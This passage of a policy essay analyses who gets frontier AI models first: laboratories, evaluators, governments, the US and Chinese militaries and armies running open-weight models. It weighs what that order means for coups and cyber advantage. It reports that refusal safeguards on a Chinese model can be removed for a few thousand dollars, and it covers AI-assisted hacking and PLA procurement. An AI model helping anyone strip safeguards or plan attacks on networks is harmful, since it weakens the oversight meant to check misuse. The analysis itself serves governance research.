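|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, for work other than building AI | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Laboratory, to improve its next models | Day 0 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Embedded evaluators, to check safety | Day 0 if the company allows it | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Government reviewers | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| The public | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
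| Military offices | Day 150 | Day 150 | Day 150 |

With a 90-day wait, government reviewers would have the model a month before the laboratory could use it for AI research. But the wait would not stop an executive from using the model for strategy or hacking on day 0, and it would not get the model to the armed forces any sooner. It would mainly make the laboratory's head start less valuable, because the laboratory could not immediately use one advance to produce the next.

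Evaluators matter more as a check on what executives do on day 0. An evaluator with an employee's access might discover that a chief executive was using an unreleased model without its usual restrictions, and could tell the government before the company was ready to act. This depends on whether evaluators can see how executives use the models. Amodei describes their job as checking safety practices and risk controls, which may not include an executive's private conversations with a model.

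Lifland (a co-author of AI 2027) and his colleagues support the evaluators and like the idea of waiting, but think Amodei's version is much too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only significantly more capable models, so a laboratory might avoid it by making many modest upgrades.

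Gemini 3.1 Pro took about two months to reach the Pentagon's unclassified portal. A delay of that length could let defenders finish urgent repairs, but it would give Congress little time to write rules for commanding military AI. Anthropic has so far committed only to an experimental 14-day wait. Lifland thought that if the company kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the same two milestones would come about two and four weeks later, respectively.

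Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, and pause that research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic urges others to be careful while racing towards superintelligence itself, which encourages them to race too.

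Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, internal use and releases, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but expects its judgements to be disputed under any process, because the science of measuring these risks is poor. Officials already have some of this power in practice. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria.

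The order of access depends largely on which agency would evaluate new models. If Congress gave the NSA the job of supplying evaluators, some of Rudd's staff could see a new model on day 0 instead of day 60, and the laboratory's lead over that part of the military would almost disappear. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would put civilians in charge of overseeing frontier AI (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Trahan argued that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Nolan. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's hackers to help test the most dangerous models, but it could decide which hackers got access, for how long and for what purpose.

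## China and armed forces that run open-weight models

In the United States, the armed forces get frontier models from companies that can refuse a contract, delay an update or fall out with the defence secretary. But an armed force can run its own copy of an open-weight model without a contract or a connection to the developer's servers, so the developer can't see how the force uses the model or take it back.

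The force still has to wait until somebody publishes a good enough model, and then install it. On the first day of use,

lag behind the best public model = gap between open and closed models at release + installation time

This is the longest the force needs to wait, because if it can also buy closed models it may get one sooner.

Installation requires a lot of hardware. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the files at 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold the model. Most national armies could probably afford that many chips if export controls let them buy them, but a small drone could not carry the hardware.

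### The gap in late 2026

Moonshot launched a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. Customers could use it that day on Moonshot's servers, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* set a 4 November deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot met the deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that others could run the model independently.

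Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to match Kimi's score on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. An army that took the 29 days from the weights' publication to 3 December to install Kimi would have been 93 days behind on its first day of use.

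If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, the army would be about six months behind the laboratory. This delay falls within the five to 11 months for an American cyber headquarters, so open weights could serve a secret network about as well as the Pentagon's suppliers do.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier than most open models. Raschka found that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, and that Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

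The estimate depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones, whose data developers can't see. Developers may be fitting their models to the public tests, so the larger gap could be the better guide to unfamiliar military work. That gap would put the army 12 to 14 months behind the laboratory. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that on another index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

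All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### How much hacking ability developers publish

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, so that the release would not push the limits of what free models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

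| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3. They also mean that Moonshot has trained a better hacking model than the one it published, so even a developer of open models may have something exclusive to offer its government. A military cyber unit has its own attack material, so it might restore some of the missing skill through training more easily than an ordinary user.

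Safeguards that make a model refuse requests are easier to undo. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing them from the newest model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing. In September an American laboratory had reported that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which was then five months old.

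The committee's chairmen concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. In April, about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview. Five months later, in September, anyone with enough chips could run a comparable model. That gap is not much shorter than six months, but far more people had the ability by the end of it.

Building exploits is only part of attacking a network. TechInformed reports that British and American government evaluators gave Kimi K3 a foothold in a deliberately vulnerable simulated company network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably do better, given its higher score on Moonshot's test, but a military command network should be much harder to attack.

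### What the Chinese military has asked for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their purchase requests. The table combines examples from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and from the House investigation, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, and GLM is Zhipu's.

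| Date of request | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network, to adapt for local use | GLM |
| March 2025 | A training range for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
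| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Medical records and help with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

Some of these requests came quickly. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*), about two months before the PLA asked for the cyber range. But a request is an early step, and the Pentagon took no more than about two months to make Gemini 3.1 Pro available to its office staff.

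The cyber range may have taken much longer to arrive. The House committees quote the same wording about "intelligent attack" from a notice dated 10 July. If that was a later notice for the same project, the PLA was still trying to buy the range more than a year after first asking. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military used DeepSeek.

The number of requests was also small in 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of requests that named DeepSeek in six months on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. That is very roughly one notice in 100,000, though most of the others presumably have nothing to do with software. Reuters counted about a dozen such tenders that year, according to Taiwan News. Neither count would include secret purchases, and McFaul and Bresnick caution that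 public documents can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

Cheung and Lau described adoption as "nascent" and reported doubts inside the PLA. Experts at its artillery and air-defence academy thought DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms. They considered DeepSeek's V3 more suitable, but it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes complained of unstable response times and tests on too few samples. The PLA therefore faces much of the same delay in fielding models as American units, even with free access to the weights.

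An armed force can run an open-weight model without relying on its developer, but it still needs suppliers to connect the model to military data and equipment. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined, perhaps because they respond faster than state-owned firms.

Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Baptista's Reuters report, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). The evidence came from more than 80 papers and patents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, can produce small, specialised models that run locally. A distilled model may copy a useful skill before any open model has it, though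 it won't copy everything the larger model can do.

The PLA's buying practices may also shorten its fielding lag. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and found a preference for prototypes and short timetables. According to The Decoder, the researchers thought slow procurement and disputes with companies such as Anthropic were weakening the United States' position, despite its advantage in computing power. However, a preference for quick experiments does not guarantee quick deployment. In an earlier review carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters could not establish whether all the military products it found in Chinese records existed.

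### Who is ahead inside China

The timing argument is about who could seize power first within one country. Anthropic is not a contender for power in Beijing, so its lead over the PLA doesn't matter for this purpose. The relevant lead is that of a Chinese developer:

developer's head start = internal lead + time from launch to open weights + the army's installation time

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch. If it had used the model internally for three months before launch and the PLA needed one month to install it, Moonshot's head start over a PLA office would be about four and a half months. That is slightly less than the five months in the American cyber headquarters' best case, even though the Chinese model was two months behind the best closed models.

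The head start would be even shorter for officers who could get a model before its release. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's best models, so the PLA would need a channel to one of them. The House committees had "moderate confidence" that a PLA cyber intelligence bureau has a channel to Zhipu, because people associated with the bureau visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits are not evidence that the bureau received an unreleased model. If it did, it would be in much the same position as the National Security Agency with Mythos.

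### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Most countries have no company training frontier models, so no domestic laboratory could seize power before the officers. This includes many of the poorer countries that have had coups before, where new coups are most common. If a president and a general both rely on open-weight models, they can download the same model on the same day.

A president with a contract for a closed foreign model could be a few months ahead of a general running an open one, which is roughly the gap between closed and open models. But a foreign government can end that advantage. A ministry abroad that depended on Mythos or Fable would have lost access during the US export restrictions of June 2026, while a general's downloaded copy of an open model would have kept working. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting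 overseas access to its most advanced models too. That could keep new versions from foreign armies but could not remove the copies they already had.

A country can also train its own open model. A public consortium in Switzerland has done so on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, according to Mozilla. The Swiss army could install this model without asking a foreign government or company, but so could everyone else in Switzerland. Lambert's list of the main open-weight releases includes no Swiss model, so an army that relies on its own country's model may face a longer lag.

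Bank breaches in South Korea suggest that attackers can have an advantage even when defenders have access to the same kind of model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks within days. Public reports cited by the House committee attributed the breaches to a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks could have used the same kind of model to look for their own weaknesses, but an attacker needs only one that the defenders have not yet repaired. Because the banks were civilian targets, the breaches provide little evidence about military networks.

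### When everyone has the same model

Open weights weaken the claim that officers would get AI too late, because no company can keep a published model from them. Open weights also remove some outside checks. An armed force that runs its own copy can decide whose instructions the model follows, and the developer cannot refuse an order, read the logs or stop supplying the model when officers misuse it.

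An open-weight release also reaches the government, rival units, opposition parties and banks, which is the best argument that officers' access to it is less dangerous than it sounds. A published model can't give officers the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. The government could use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in its networks before officers attacked them. Officers would need something the others lacked, such as more chips, private training data or an unreleased version.

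Officers can sometimes seize power without better AI than the government has. If both sides have the same model, the officers keep the advantage of their troops and weapons. They can also use the model to plan with fewer people, which leaves the government fewer potential informers, however good its own AI is.
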